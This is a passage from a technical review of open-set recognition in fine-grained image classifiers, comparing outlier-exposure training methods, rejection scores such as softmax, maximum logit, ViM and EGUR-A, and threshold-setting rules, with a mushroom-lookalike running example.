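Synthetic outliers are limited by the generator's training data. A generator trained only on field mushrooms can produce unusual field mushrooms, but nothing in its data shows that their poisonous relative stains yellow. If it generates features instead of images, it can only recombine what the encoder already records.

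### Real images of related species

Open-Insect provides extra moth species for training as well as unknown species for testing. Chen, Lang and colleagues picked 8,000 extra species each for North America and Europe and 4,000 for Central America, with 20 photographs per species. None of the extra species for a region is among that region's known or unknown species.

They started from a classifier trained on the known species and continued its training in several ways. Outlier exposure and MixOE work as described above. The Energy method trains the classifier to give outliers low logits overall, rather than equal ones. NovelBranch and Extended add a second linear layer that shares the encoder and has additional outputs for the extra species. NovelBranch treats these species as one class, while Extended gives each its own. Both compute the rejection score from the original layer, so the extra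 species can affect the score only through the encoder.

Each cell gives the AUROC for local moths, Australian moths and non-moths, in that order.

| Training | North America | Europe | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known species only | 86.7 / 93.6 / 94.3 | 86.0 / 93.2 / 94.5 | 86.7 / 88.0 / 89.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 79.8 / 86.3 / 90.1 | 75.4 / 84.6 / 89.6 | 89.5 / 94.0 / 92.1 |
| MixOE | 86.2 / 92.5 / 94.4 | 85.2 / 91.9 / 94.1 | 86.2 / 87.9 / 90.1 |
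| Energy | 87.4 / 95.1 / 92.5 | 84.6 / 94.8 / 89.5 | 90.0 / 93.8 / 91.2 |
| NovelBranch | 85.5 / 94.1 / 90.0 | 83.9 / 93.8 / 91.7 | 87.8 / 89.7 / 91.1 |
| Extended | 83.5 / 92.2 / 86.1 | 82.6 / 91.9 / 89.4 | 86.9 / 89.0 / 89.3 |

In Central America, the best method improved rejection of local species by 3.3 points and of Australian species by 6.0. In North America, the best gain on local species was 0.7 points, and in Europe every method made rejection worse. The first row uses the maximum softmax probability and averages three runs. The other rows are single runs, each reported with whichever of several scores performed best, so the smallest gains may not be real.

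The number of photographs of known species may explain the difference between regions. Central America has by far the fewest, and the 80,000 extra photographs more than doubled its training set. The other two regions already had about a million each, so the extra moths probably added little that the encoder had not already learned. Retraining the North American classifier on a tenth of its photographs would test this.

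Ordinary outlier exposure lost seven points on local species in North America and over ten in Europe. It also lowered accuracy on known species by four to five points in both regions. A likely reason is that many of the extra moths closely resemble known ones, so training the classifier to have minimal confidence on them also lowers its confidence on the known species.

Chen, Lang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that related images help with lookalikes. They kept the Energy method but replaced the extra moths with everyday objects from TinyImageNet. In Central America, AUROC on local moths fell from 90.1% to 85.3%, below the 86.7% of the classifier trained only on known species, while AUROC on non-moth insects rose from 91.3% to 93.9%. Each result is again from one run.

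They also varied the number of extra species while keeping the total number of photographs fixed. Using more species, with fewer photographs of each, improved the rejection of local moths but made less difference for Australian ones.

### What target an outlier should have

A school bus looks more like a truck than a cat, but outlier exposure gives it the same target probability for both. Wan and colleagues argue that this discards useful information. Their alternative, AOE, divides the outlier's logits by a temperature T, applies the softmax, and uses the result as the outlier's target.

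Suppose another Agaricus species in the training outliers has logits of 7.2, 1.5 and 1, which give "field mushroom" a probability of 0.995. With T = 4, its target is 0.69, 0.17 and 0.15. Training lowers the top probability towards 0.69, and the probability keeps falling because the program recomputes the target as the logits change. The classifier still gives "field mushroom" a higher probability than "chanterelle". The program learns T within a range of 1 to 10.

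Wan and colleagues support the idea with a theorem, but it gives only an upper limit on the average gap between the scores of known images and outliers. A smaller upper limit does not prove that the gap itself is smaller. The experiments are more informative. The table gives FPR95, where lower is better.

| Known classes | Unknown images | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
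| CIFAR-10 | near | 48.2% | 19.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 31.7% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 54.8% | 30.7% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 58.7% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | near | 54.8% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | far | 35.4% | 35.2% | 33.1% |

AOE improved on outlier exposure by 0.6 to 2.4 points on near unknowns and by 2.1 to 8.7 points on far ones. The largest gain was on far unknowns, although the argument for keeping similarities seems to apply most to near ones. None of these tests used species from the same genus.

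For each extra moth, *CUBE* (2026) finds the few known species that the moth most resembles and lowers only their combined probability. It also gives every known species an "exit", a second logit that competes with the species' own. Training raises the exit for extra moths that resemble the species and lowers it for real members. After training, the system also compares each photograph with the average features of each extra species. If one of these matches more closely than the predicted known species, the system treats the photograph as more likely to show an unknown species.

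On Central America's local moths, a ConvNeXt-T network trained only on known species had an AUROC of 92.9%. Lowering the probability of the most similar species raised it to 94.9%, and the exits and training on blended features together raised it to 95.6%. The full system reached 95.8%, compared with 95.0% for both MixOE and Extended on the same network. MixOE had not helped with the ResNet-50 in the earlier experiments, so a ranking of these methods on one network may not hold on another.

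### Rare skin conditions

Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, used 14,427 cases, each with up to six photographs. The 26 most common skin conditions were the known classes. Another 199 conditions had fewer than 100 cases each, some only one, too few for a classifier to learn reliably but enough to supply outliers. They split these 199 conditions into 68 for training, 66 for choosing settings and 65 for the final test.

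Their classifier has 94 outputs, one for each of the 26 known conditions and the 68 training outliers. The hierarchical loss has two terms:

L = −log p(correct condition) + λ · [−log p(correct group)]

The two groups are "known" and "outlier", and a group's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its conditions. Suppose the model sees a case of a rare condition and assigns 0.3 to that condition, 0.4 to the other rare ones together and 0.3 to the known ones. The loss term for the individual condition is then 1.20, and the term for the group is 0.36. The group term falls as more probability goes to rare conditions, even the wrong ones. This matters because the system rejects a case when the total outlier probability is high, and an unseen condition may partly resemble several of the 68 without closely matching any of them.

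| Training | AUROC | Accuracy on known conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Known conditions only | 72.1% | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 72.9% | 68.2% |
| One class for all outliers | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| 68 outlier classes | 78.3% | 75.6% |
| 68 outlier classes and group term, λ = 0.1 | 79.4% | 74.0% |
| 68 outlier classes and group term, λ = 1 | 71.3% | 50.5% |

Putting the outliers in one class of their own raised AUROC by 3.5 points over training on known conditions only, and splitting that class into 68 raised it by another 2.7 points. The group term added about one point, roughly as much as results varied between runs, and seriously hurt performance when its weight was too high. These results are for an encoder pretrained on a very large photo collection. With three other kinds of pretraining, the hierarchical loss also gave a better AUROC than a single outlier class, but it lowered accuracy on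 known conditions by 2.3 to 5.3 points.

Roy and colleagues found that adding more outliers helped throughout the range they tried. AUROC was 73.1% with 17 outlier conditions, 77.4% with 34, 78.7% with 51 and 79.4% with all 68. The number of cases also grew, from 230 to 1,111, so these results do not show whether variety or quantity mattered more. The moth experiment, which kept the number of photographs fixed, suggests that variety mattered more.

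### When the training outliers resemble the test

The main objection to these results is that a classifier may reject the test's unknown classes because it has trained on very similar images. Zhang and colleagues criticise an earlier study that used ImageNet as labelled outliers and then tested on birds and dogs. ImageNet contains both, so the test measures how well a classifier recognises categories it has already seen.

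Training outliers and test unknowns may need to come from different sources as well as different categories. In Wan and colleagues' CIFAR tests, the training outliers are TinyImageNet pictures, and TinyImageNet is also one of the two near test sets. The categories differ, but a classifier could learn to recognise how the pictures were made. That might explain why outlier exposure lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-100 by 24 points for near unknowns and only four for far ones, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. If the classifier rejected every TinyImageNet picture, the average near FPR95 of 30.7% would mean that it accepted 61% of the pictures in the other near set. Separate results for the two sets would show whether this happened.

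Another problem with the ImageNet test is that many of the supposedly unseen pictures probably show objects from the classes used as training outliers. Those outliers are the 800 ImageNet classes outside the known 200. The test's near unknowns include the hard split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, where Bitterwolf and colleagues often found objects from the full 1,000 ImageNet classes.

A model can also use metadata, rather than appearance, to tell that an image is from outside the known categories. A version of CUBE that uses each photograph's location reached an AUROC of 99.7% on the Australian moths, whose coordinates are far from Central America. On the photographs from Barro Colorado, it did slightly worse than the version without location.

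A fair test first divides the outside categories, rather than their images, into separate groups for training, tuning and testing, as Roy and colleagues did. Open-Insect also excludes from training any genus that occurs only among the test's unknown species. The known images, outliers and test images should come from the same source, and the encoder's pretraining data, like the outliers, should be checked for overlap with the test's unknown categories. Zhang and colleagues removed bird pictures from their outliers but started from an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, which has many bird classes.

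Roy and colleagues point out that strict separation may underestimate performance in practice, because a clinic will also see the rare conditions used as outliers in training. A developer can report performance on new photographs of those outlier categories separately from performance on categories absent from training, since only the latter measures open-set recognition.

### Which outside images to collect

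If a lookalike is both common and dangerous, like the yellow stainer, the developer should collect enough photographs of it to make it a known class. The app can then show a warning when it predicts that class, and the developer can measure directly how often the app confuses the lookalike with a field mushroom.

For the remaining lookalikes, the best outliers are other species in the same genera as the known ones, including species from neighbouring regions. Twenty photographs of each of 50 Agaricus species would probably help more than 1,000 photographs of one species. An expert should check the labels, because a photograph labelled only "Agaricus" may show a field mushroom, and using it as an outlier would train the classifier to be less confident about a species it has to accept.

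If users will also photograph everyday objects or unrelated fungi, some images of these are worth including, since the related moths were less useful for rejecting other insects. A developer who can't get any related images can try MixOE with generic web photographs, but can expect only a modest improvement on lookalikes.

Training on outside images probably helps less when the known classes already have hundreds of thousands of photographs. Before paying for a large collection, the developer can train with a few dozen outside species and then with twice as many, testing each time on lookalikes from species kept out of training. If rejection does not improve, or accuracy on the known species falls, more outside images of the same kind are probably not worth the cost.

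## Choosing the score that separates known from unknown

After training a classifier, the developer can still change the score used to decide which photographs it accepts. This rarely requires retraining the encoder, so it takes much less work than trying another training method. But no score can separate images whose features overlap (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026, *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*).

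### Four families of scores

Confidence scores use only the classifier's outputs. The maximum softmax probability and the maximum logit belong here, and so does the energy score, which combines the support for all known classes:

S_energy(x) = log Σ_c exp(l_c)

Some papers call this quantity the negative energy. It links the other two scores, because the logarithm of the highest softmax probability equals the highest logit minus S_energy. The invented logits below are for field mushroom, horse mushroom and chanterelle, in that order.

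| Photograph | Logits | Highest probability | Highest logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field mushroom, sharp | 9, 3, 2 | 0.997 | 9 | 9.0 |
| Field mushroom, blurred | 6, 0, −1 | 0.997 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Unseen Agaricus species | 7.5, 6.5, 1 | 0.73 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Garden ornament | 2, −4, −5 | 0.997 | 2 | 2.0 |

The unseen Agaricus resembles two known species, so the softmax splits the probability between them and its score is low. Its maximum logit is still above the blurred field mushroom's. The garden ornament has a very low maximum logit but a softmax score as high as a real field mushroom's. Energy ranks the Agaricus slightly higher than the maximum logit does, because the horse mushroom logit also adds to its total.

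Distance scores compare an image's features with those of the training images. Lang and colleagues divide each feature vector by its length, which gives f̃, and use the distance to the nearest training image:

S_NN(x) = −min_i ‖f̃(x) − f̃(x_i)‖

(As printed, their formula takes the minimum of the negative distances. That would pick the furthest training image, while the text describes the nearest.)

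Disagreement scores need several networks, usually trained from different random starting weights. If p_m is the probability distribution from network m and p_E is the average over all M networks, the score is

S_KLD(x) = −Σ_(m=1…M) KL(p_E ‖ p_m)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_c p_E(c) log(p_E(c)/p_m(c)), which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. Suppose one network gives "field mushroom" 0.9 and "horse mushroom" 0.1, and a second network gives the reverse. Each has a divergence of 0.51 from the average, so the score is −1.02. If both networks give each species 0.5, the score is zero, the same as when both are certain of one species. The score therefore doesn't detect doubt or misplaced confidence that the networks share. For example, five networks that all rely on a white cap and a ring will probably agree that a yellow stainer is a field mushroom.

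Residual scores look for features that known images don't have. The developer finds the directions in feature space along which known training images mainly vary, and calls the space they span the known subspace. If Π f(x) is the part of the feature vector inside that subspace, the residual is the length of what remains:

ρ(x) = ‖f(x) − Π f(x)‖

Suppose the encoder has a feature for yellow staining that is near zero in every known image. A yellow stainer with a value of 0.6 on that feature then has a residual of about 0.6, even if the linear layer gives the feature no weight and the logits don't change. The residual can therefore reveal a new detail that doesn't affect the logits, provided the encoder records it. If the known classes include horse mushrooms, which also stain slightly yellow, the subspace may include the staining direction, and the residual would then miss it. The best-known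 score of this kind, ViM (virtual-logit matching), converts the residual into an extra logit that competes with those of the known classes.

Other scores combine these quantities. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by the image's average similarity to its closest training images, giving more weight to those the model classifies confidently. PostMax divides the highest logit by the length of the feature vector, then converts the ratio to a number between 0 and 1 by comparing it with ratios from correctly classified training images. The conversion doesn't change how the images rank, so the ratio determines how well PostMax separates known from unknown.

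### How the ranking changes with distance

Lang and colleagues compared the maximum logit, disagreement and nearest-neighbour distance on iNat2021-OSR, using groups of five networks. The maximum logit had the highest AUROC for both birds and insects when the unknowns were one to six hops away. Disagreement did best for the most distant unknowns, and nearest-neighbour distance came last for both the closest and the most distant.

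These are the results for unknown species one hop away, which share a genus with a known species.

| Score | AUROC, birds | AUROC, insects | AUPR, birds | AUPR, insects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 70.1% | 78.0% | 65.5% | 76.4% |
| Disagreement | 67.0% | 74.6% | 59.4% | 65.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 64.1% | 72.6% | 61.7% | 68.0% |

Disagreement scores higher than nearest-neighbour distance on AUROC but lower on AUPR, which depends more on the unknown images at the top of the ranking. This would make sense if the five networks often agree with confidence on the wrong species. Disagreement may therefore be the worst of the three scores on lookalikes for a developer worried about confident mistakes, and it also requires training and running five networks.

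Disagreement between networks may work well on the most distant unknowns because these are plants and fungi. Lang and colleagues suspect that background leaves in the training photographs make plants look familiar. That would raise the logits, but networks with different starting weights could still assign the same leaf to different birds.

Which of the two weaker scores performs better depends on training. With the adversarial loss, which discourages features shared by related species, nearest-neighbour distance overtook disagreement on AUROC as well, by 1.7 points on birds and 4.4 on insects. The maximum logit still outperformed both.

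When Lang and colleagues kept the feature vectors at their original lengths for the nearest-neighbour score, AUROC fell at one hop and rose at seven. Length evidently helps to reject distant images, but a lookalike's vector may be as long as a known image's, in which case including length mostly adds noise.

The distance score still performs poorly with a stronger encoder. Chen and colleagues used frozen DINOv2 features and set a nearest-neighbour threshold that rejected about 5% of the known images in each dataset. The system then accepted 61% of unknown birds and 90% of unknown aircraft.

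In the largest comparison on fine-grained data, Chen, Lang and colleagues tested three groups of methods, 38 in all, on Open-Insect's moths: scores added to a finished classifier, changes to the training, and training on auxiliary images. They conclude that simple scores added after training remain a strong baseline. For example, none of the auxiliary methods described above beat the plain softmax score on Europe's local moths. A developer should therefore try the simple scores before adopting a special training method.

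### Softmax against logits on lookalikes

Vaze and colleagues recommended the maximum logit in 2021, and it has since become the usual choice in fine-grained work. Lang and colleagues' ranking doesn't test that recommendation because the maximum logit was the only confidence score it included.

The experiments with SmoothOperator, a way of adjusting label smoothing during training, allow a comparison between the maximum logit and softmax. Bahavan and colleagues used four training methods on three datasets, each with and without SmoothOperator, which gives 24 comparisons for easy unknown classes and 24 for hard ones. The maximum logit had the higher AUROC in all 24 comparisons on the easy classes. On the hard classes, softmax had the higher AUROC in 18, the maximum logit in five, and the two tied in one.

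The table shows AUROC for SpHOR, the training method with the best results overall, without SmoothOperator.

| Score | CUB, easy / hard | Aircraft, easy / hard | Cars, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 80.8% / 72.2% | 84.4% / 78.0% | 90.3% / 81.4% |
| Maximum logit | 82.2% / 70.9% | 85.9% / 76.9% | 90.4% / 81.2% |
| PostMax | 82.5% / 71.0% | 86.3% / 75.7% | 90.3% / 81.1% |
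| NNGuide | 77.8% / 66.5% | 83.0% / 76.0% | 88.2% / 80.0% |

PostMax, the most elaborate of the scores that do well here, is best on two of the easy splits but worse than softmax on all three hard ones. Softmax beats the maximum logit only slightly on hard classes. Its largest lead in any of the comparisons is 1.3 points, on CUB, and its average lead is 0.3 points when SmoothOperator is excluded. On easy classes, the maximum logit is ahead by 1.4 points on average.

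Bahavan and colleagues tuned SmoothOperator with the softmax score, which could have favoured softmax. But softmax also had the higher AUROC in 10 of the 12 hard comparisons without SmoothOperator, so the tuning doesn't explain softmax's lead.

Softmax does even better on OSCR, leading in 21 of the 24 hard comparisons. When a known image lies between two known species, its softmax score drops and the classifier is more likely to name the wrong species. The low score reduces AUROC, but it doesn't affect OSCR if the label is wrong.

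The reversal probably occurs because softmax ignores the overall level of the logits. That level was the only sign that the garden ornament was unknown. With a field mushroom and an unseen Agaricus, however, the level may depend more on lighting, blur or the size of the mushroom in the frame than on the species. Ignoring it then removes noise and leaves the differences between the known species' logits, which may be smaller for an unseen relative.

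The SmoothOperator experiments partly support this explanation. Longer feature vectors give larger logits, so the maximum logit should do better relative to softmax when length alone separates known from unknown images well. With SupCon on the hard aircraft classes, length reached an AUROC of 73.7%, and the maximum logit was 0.6 points better than softmax. With SpHOR, length reached only 65.8%, and softmax was 1.1 points better. Across the 12 hard comparisons without SmoothOperator, the correlation between the AUROC of length and softmax's advantage over the maximum logit is about −0.8. The easy classes don't show this pattern, so length can't be the whole explanation.

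The results on frozen DINOv2 features are less uniform. Chen and colleagues report these AUROCs:

| Score | CUB | Aircraft | Hard ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 85.2% | 64.8% | 84.6% |
| Maximum logit | 83.6% | 56.5% | 89.9% |
| Energy | 83.1% | 55.5% | 90.1% |
| ViM | 82.6% | 65.3% | 91.8% |

Softmax again beats the maximum logit, by 1.6 points on birds and 8.3 on aircraft, but it loses by 5.3 on hard ImageNet. The gap on aircraft is large because the maximum logit barely exceeds chance there. The frozen encoder may capture little more than that the picture shows an airliner, which would raise the logits of many variants at once.

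Van den Bergh and colleagues also found logits better on ImageNet. They trained networks from scratch on three selections of ImageNet classes, in which the unknown classes are increasingly close to the known ones in WordNet. They class a score as "magnitude-aware" if it takes the length of the feature vector into account, as the maximum logit, PostMax and GHOST do. When the networks trained only on known classes, such scores consistently did better than softmax and OpenMax, an older method. (Softmax also responds to length, but less so once one class dominates.)

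Results on ImageNet may differ from those on the bird and aircraft tests because "hard" means something different in each. Vaze and colleagues graded ImageNet classes by total distance, which doesn't ensure that a hard class closely matches any known one. Chen and colleagues also used only 500 known classes, so the nearest relatives of some unknown classes will be missing from the known set. Many of these "hard" images may therefore behave like the easy ones in CUB.

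The photographs also differ: ImageNet pictures often show several objects from known classes, while most CUB pictures show one bird. When several known classes divide the softmax probability between them, a clearly known image gets a low softmax score, though its highest logit can stay high. Cropping the ImageNet photographs to a single object and scoring them again would show how much of the difference comes from having several objects in the picture.

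On present evidence, softmax is the better first choice for rejecting lookalikes in a classifier of species or product variants, though its gain over the maximum logit may be under a point. If most unknown images will be unrelated objects, the maximum logit is the better choice. A system that will see both kinds of unknowns can set a threshold on each score and accept an image only if it passes both. In the mushroom example, this would reject the Agaricus for its low probability and the ornament for its low logit. Each extra threshold also rejects some known images, so a fair comparison must keep the total share of known images rejected the same.

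### Scores that clash with the training method

The best score also depends on whether the classifier trained on images from outside the known classes. Van den Bergh and colleagues combined five training methods with five scores. Two of the methods, cross-entropy and ARPL, used only known classes. Each score added about the same amount to performance with either one, so a developer using these methods can choose the training method and the score separately.

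This stops being true with outlier exposure. Training the model to assign outliers equal probabilities across the known classes tends to shorten their feature vectors. Objectosphere, a related method from Dhamija and colleagues, shortens them deliberately. If the outliers resemble a known class, that class's images also get shorter vectors. Van den Bergh and colleagues call this magnitude collapse. A score that treats short vectors as a sign of an unknown class will reject these known images.

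To show the effect on a small scale, they trained on handwritten digits and used letters that look like 1 or 9 as outliers. With outlier exposure and Objectosphere, the system accepted and correctly labelled between 58% and 89% of the 1s, depending on the method and score. For digits other than 1 and 9, the figure was always above 96%. The drop was mainly in one class, so the overall average would have hidden it.

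Giving the outliers a class of their own avoids the problem, because the classifier must then assign them to that class confidently, which requires features with a large enough norm. On the hardest ImageNet selection, combining this training with PostMax produced the largest gain, 8.3 points. With Objectosphere, PostMax made performance 1.2 points worse. The usual small tests did not reveal this problem. On CIFAR+N, where the outliers look little like the known classes, all the methods that used outliers improved OSCR, by up to 5.9 points with the softmax score.

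Magnitude collapse might also explain some of the harm that outlier exposure did on Open-Insect's North American and European moths. To test this, one could compare the feature lengths of known moths that have a close relative among the outliers with those of known moths that don't. If the first group has much shorter vectors, the remedy is to change the training rather than the score.

### Checking the evidence for one class

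The scores described so far measure how known an image looks in general or how strongly the classifier prefers one label. Chen and colleagues propose EGUR-A, which tests whether an image has enough in common with the training images of its predicted class. It works on a frozen encoder with an ordinary linear classifier on top.

Let c be the predicted class. EGUR-A runs four local checks:

1. **Support.** The image must lie close to training images of class c. The measure is a nearest-neighbour distance d_c, with a separate limit for each class, because some classes are more varied than others.
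2. **Uniqueness.** It must lie closer to class c than to any other class. The measure is the ratio of d_c to the smallest such distance for another class.
3. **Local consistency.** Most of the nearest training images, whatever their class, must have the label c.
4. **Prototype advantage.** The image must be closer to the centre of class c than to the centre of the nearest other class. The measure is the difference between the two distances, divided by the distance to the other centre.

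The program converts each measure into a strength s between 0 and 1, where 1 is the strongest evidence for class c. Support, for example, is 1 − d_c/τ_c, where τ_c is the limit for that class, with negative values set to zero. The local risk depends only on the weakest check:

r_local = 1 − min(s_1, s_2, s_3, s_4)

Chen and colleagues use the minimum because they regard each condition as necessary. With an average, an image far outside the class could still score high if all its neighbours shared its label.

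A global check then uses the residual ρ, rescaled with statistics from known training images to a risk r_res between 0 and 1. The total risk is

r = α · r_local + (1 − α) · r_res

and the system accepts the image if r is at or below a threshold set on known images.

Suppose the classifier labels two photographs "field mushroom", each with a probability above 0.99, but only one shows a field mushroom and the other shows a yellow stainer. All the numbers in this example are invented. The distance limit for field mushrooms and the limit for the uniqueness ratio are both 1. Local consistency must exceed one half to count, and the prototype advantage must be positive.

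| Check | Field mushroom | Strength | Yellow stainer | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to field mushroom images | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Ratio to distance from horse mushroom images | 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Field mushrooms among ten neighbours | 10 | 1.0 | 8 | 0.6 |
| Distances to the two centres | 0.4 and 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 and 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Weakest strength | | 0.6 | | 0.2 |

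The calculation for the yellow stainer then runs as follows.

1. The weakest strength is 0.2, so the local risk is 0.8.
2. Its residual risk is 0.5, because part of its feature vector lies outside the known subspace.
3. With α = 0.6, the total risk is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68.

The real field mushroom has a local risk of 0.4 and a residual risk of 0.2, for a total of 0.32. With a threshold of 0.5, the system accepts the field mushroom and rejects the yellow stainer, although softmax does not separate them. The yellow stainer fails mainly because it lies almost as close to the horse mushrooms as to the field mushrooms. If the encoder had placed it in the middle of the field mushrooms, it would have passed all four checks.

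The four strengths aren't on a common scale. An image gets the top score for prototype advantage only if it sits exactly at the centre of its class, while ten matching neighbours are enough for the top score on consistency. The minimum of the four may therefore often come from the check with the strictest scale. Setting the threshold on known images partly corrects for this. A run with each check rescaled to the same spread on known images would show whether the remaining difference in scale matters.

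Ablations on aircraft suggest that the support check and its separate limits for each class are important. High-confidence false acceptance was 24.1% with all four checks and no residual, 61.9% without the support check, and 57.7% when all classes shared the same limits. The last two versions also rejected slightly fewer known images (64% and 65%, compared with 70%), but that difference is too small to explain such large increases. The evidence for the other checks is weaker. Removing the prototype check raised false acceptance only to 28.9% and lowered the rejection of known images to 65%.

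The program chooses α from known images alone. It sets α to 0.2 if the residual risk varies less across these images, relative to its average, than the local risk does. Otherwise, it finds the α that keeps the largest number of correctly labelled known images and subtracts 0.2. This gives 0.8 for CUB, 0.6 for aircraft and 0.2 for hard ImageNet. Chen and colleagues justify the subtraction partly by its effect on unknown aircraft, so the rule isn't fully independent of the test. On Stanford Cars, which they held out when designing the rule, it picked the best of five values.

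### EGUR-A, ViM and softmax at equal known rejection

For a fair comparison, Chen and colleagues set the other scores' thresholds to match EGUR-A's known rejection rate on each dataset. In the table, "high-confidence" again means a probability of at least 0.9.

| Test set | Known images rejected | Unknown images counted | Softmax | ViM | EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 41.1% | high-confidence | 26.1% | 24.6% | 19.8% |
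| CUB | 41.1% | all | 9.7% | 12.9% | 11.6% |
| Aircraft | 69.8% | high-confidence | 32.6% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| Aircraft | 69.8% | all | 11.6% | 7.8% | 8.8% |
| Hard ImageNet | 23.8% | high-confidence | 84.7% | 36.0% | 33.6% |
| Hard ImageNet | 23.8% | all | 24.1% | 11.6% | 12.7% |

EGUR-A accepts the smallest share of high-confidence unknowns on all three datasets. Across all unknown images, ViM does better on aircraft and hard ImageNet, and softmax does best on CUB. The share of known images rejected, especially for aircraft, is far higher than most applications could tolerate.

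The comparison on high-confidence images is biased against softmax because the metric selects the unknown images that softmax scores highly, so ViM is the fairer comparison for EGUR-A.

EGUR-A's gains over ViM are modest. Chen and colleagues' counts imply about 640 high-confidence unknown birds and 450 aircraft, so EGUR-A's advantage is about 30 birds and a dozen aircraft. On hard ImageNet, when they resample the images within each unknown class in their supplement, ViM averages 34.7% and EGUR-A 33.6%, which reduces the gap from 2.4 points to about one.

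It is also unclear how much combining the local checks with the residual helps. At the same rejection rates for knowns, the residual alone accepted 7.0% of high-confidence unknowns on aircraft and 32.3% on hard ImageNet, as good as EGUR-A or slightly better. On CUB it accepted 33.8%, but the local checks alone did as well as EGUR-A, accepting 19.6% of high-confidence unknowns and 8.8% of all unknowns, compared with softmax's 9.7% of all unknowns. Either the residual or the local checks would therefore have been enough on each dataset, but EGUR-A can weight them without knowing in advance which one is sufficient.

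At the same known rejection rate, softmax kept more correctly labelled known images than EGUR-A on all three datasets: 58.6% against 58.0% on CUB, 29.5% against 27.0% on aircraft and 70.3% against 66.8% on hard ImageNet. More of the known images it rejected were ones the classifier had mislabelled, an advantage that false acceptance rates don't measure. If confusing two known species is as dangerous as accepting an unknown one, this advantage may matter more than a small improvement in rejecting unknowns.

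On CUB, AUROC is 85.2% for softmax, 82.6% for ViM and 80.6% for EGUR-A, the reverse of their order on high-confidence unknowns, so it would have led to a different choice. To choose among them, a developer can train once with a few known species left out, then set each score's threshold to reject the same tolerable share of the remaining known images. The developer can then count how many photographs of the left-out species each score accepts, with a separate count for those that the classifier labels with high confidence.

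## Setting the threshold and judging whether the system is fit for use

After choosing a score, the developer sets the threshold θ, usually using only photographs of known classes, because photographs of unknown classes are scarce or unavailable.

### A threshold from known images

Suppose the developer has 99 photographs of the three edible species that played no part in training the classifier or choosing the score. The developer sorts them by score and sets θ at the fifth-lowest. A new photograph of an edible species is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in this ranking, so it has a 5% chance of scoring below θ. Conformal methods, which build statistical guarantees from such rankings, write the same rule as a p-value:

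p = (1 + number of held-out known images scoring no higher than the new one) / (n + 1)

They reject the image if p is at most the chosen rate α, here 5%.

Setting the threshold on held-out photographs of known species works for any classifier and any score, but only if future photographs of those species come from the same source. Twenty photographs of the same mushroom provide little more information than one.

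The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 photographs the developer might have collected, a limit that *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also notes for its robot alarms. For one set in 20, the threshold will reject more than 9% of known photographs. With 999 photographs and θ at the fiftieth-lowest score, the 9% falls to about 6%.

*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) shows how to get a firmer guarantee from a finite validation set. In the example, lowering θ to the second-lowest of the 99 scores gives 95% confidence that the system rejects at most 5% of known photographs. The system then rejects only 2% of them on average, but accepts more lookalikes.

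None of these calculations limits the share of lookalikes accepted. In *ASAT*, Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) report that the usual thresholds accept between 32% and 91% of unknown images when CIFAR-10 is the known set.

### When to use real unknowns

A developer without unknown images can leave out some known classes and use them as unknowns to set the threshold. *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (2026), which identifies people by their veins, treats some known people as strangers and picks a threshold that keeps the rate of falsely accepting them below a limit. (It also suggests choosing the threshold that maximises AUROC, which can't work because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.) Adding the left-out classes back changes the scores, so the final classifier needs a new threshold.

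Real lookalikes are better evidence, as long as the species used to set the threshold are not also used in the test. *COSTARR* (2025) uses a metric built on this separation, operational open-set accuracy, which measures accuracy on test data at a threshold predicted from validation data.

Testing on a small set of lookalikes can reveal a bad threshold more easily than it can confirm a good one. If the system accepts none of 59 independent photographs of yellow stainers, the developer can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than about 5% of such photographs, but this result does not apply to any other poisonous species.

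With estimates of both kinds of error, the developer can choose the threshold that minimises the expected cost:

cost(θ) = (1 − π) · c_K · R(θ) + π · c_U · A(θ)

Here π is the share of images that are unknown when the system is in use, R(θ) is the share of known images rejected, and A(θ) is the share of unknown images accepted. c_K and c_U are the weights given to these two errors. *C2AE* (2019) used a rule of this kind with equal weights, and simulated unknown images by pairing known ones with the wrong class.

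### One threshold or one per class

A global threshold that rejects 5% of known photographs might reject 13% of chanterelles and 1% of each of the other two species. To prevent this, the developer can group the held-out photographs by the label the classifier gives them and set a threshold within each group. The grouping has to be by predicted label because the true label is unknown when the system is in use.

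A 5% rule needs at least 19 photographs in each group. With fewer, the lowest possible p-value is above 5%, so the rule would never reject an image with that label. The developer can pool photographs of several similar rare species.

Class-specific limits helped in Chen and colleagues' aircraft tests of EGUR-A, but the limits applied to distances within the method, not to its final threshold.

### How many rejections are right

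The value of a rejection depends on how often users photograph unknown species. Chen and colleagues report an FPR95 of 82.4% for softmax on CUB. If FPR95 has its usual definition, a threshold that accepts 95% of known images also accepts 82.4% of lookalikes.

| Lookalikes among 1,000 photographs | Lookalikes accepted | Lookalikes caught | Known images rejected | Share of rejections that are right | Lookalikes among accepted images |
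|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 50 | 3% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 41 | 9 | 48 | 16% | 4.4% |
| 300 | 247 | 53 | 35 | 60% | 27% |

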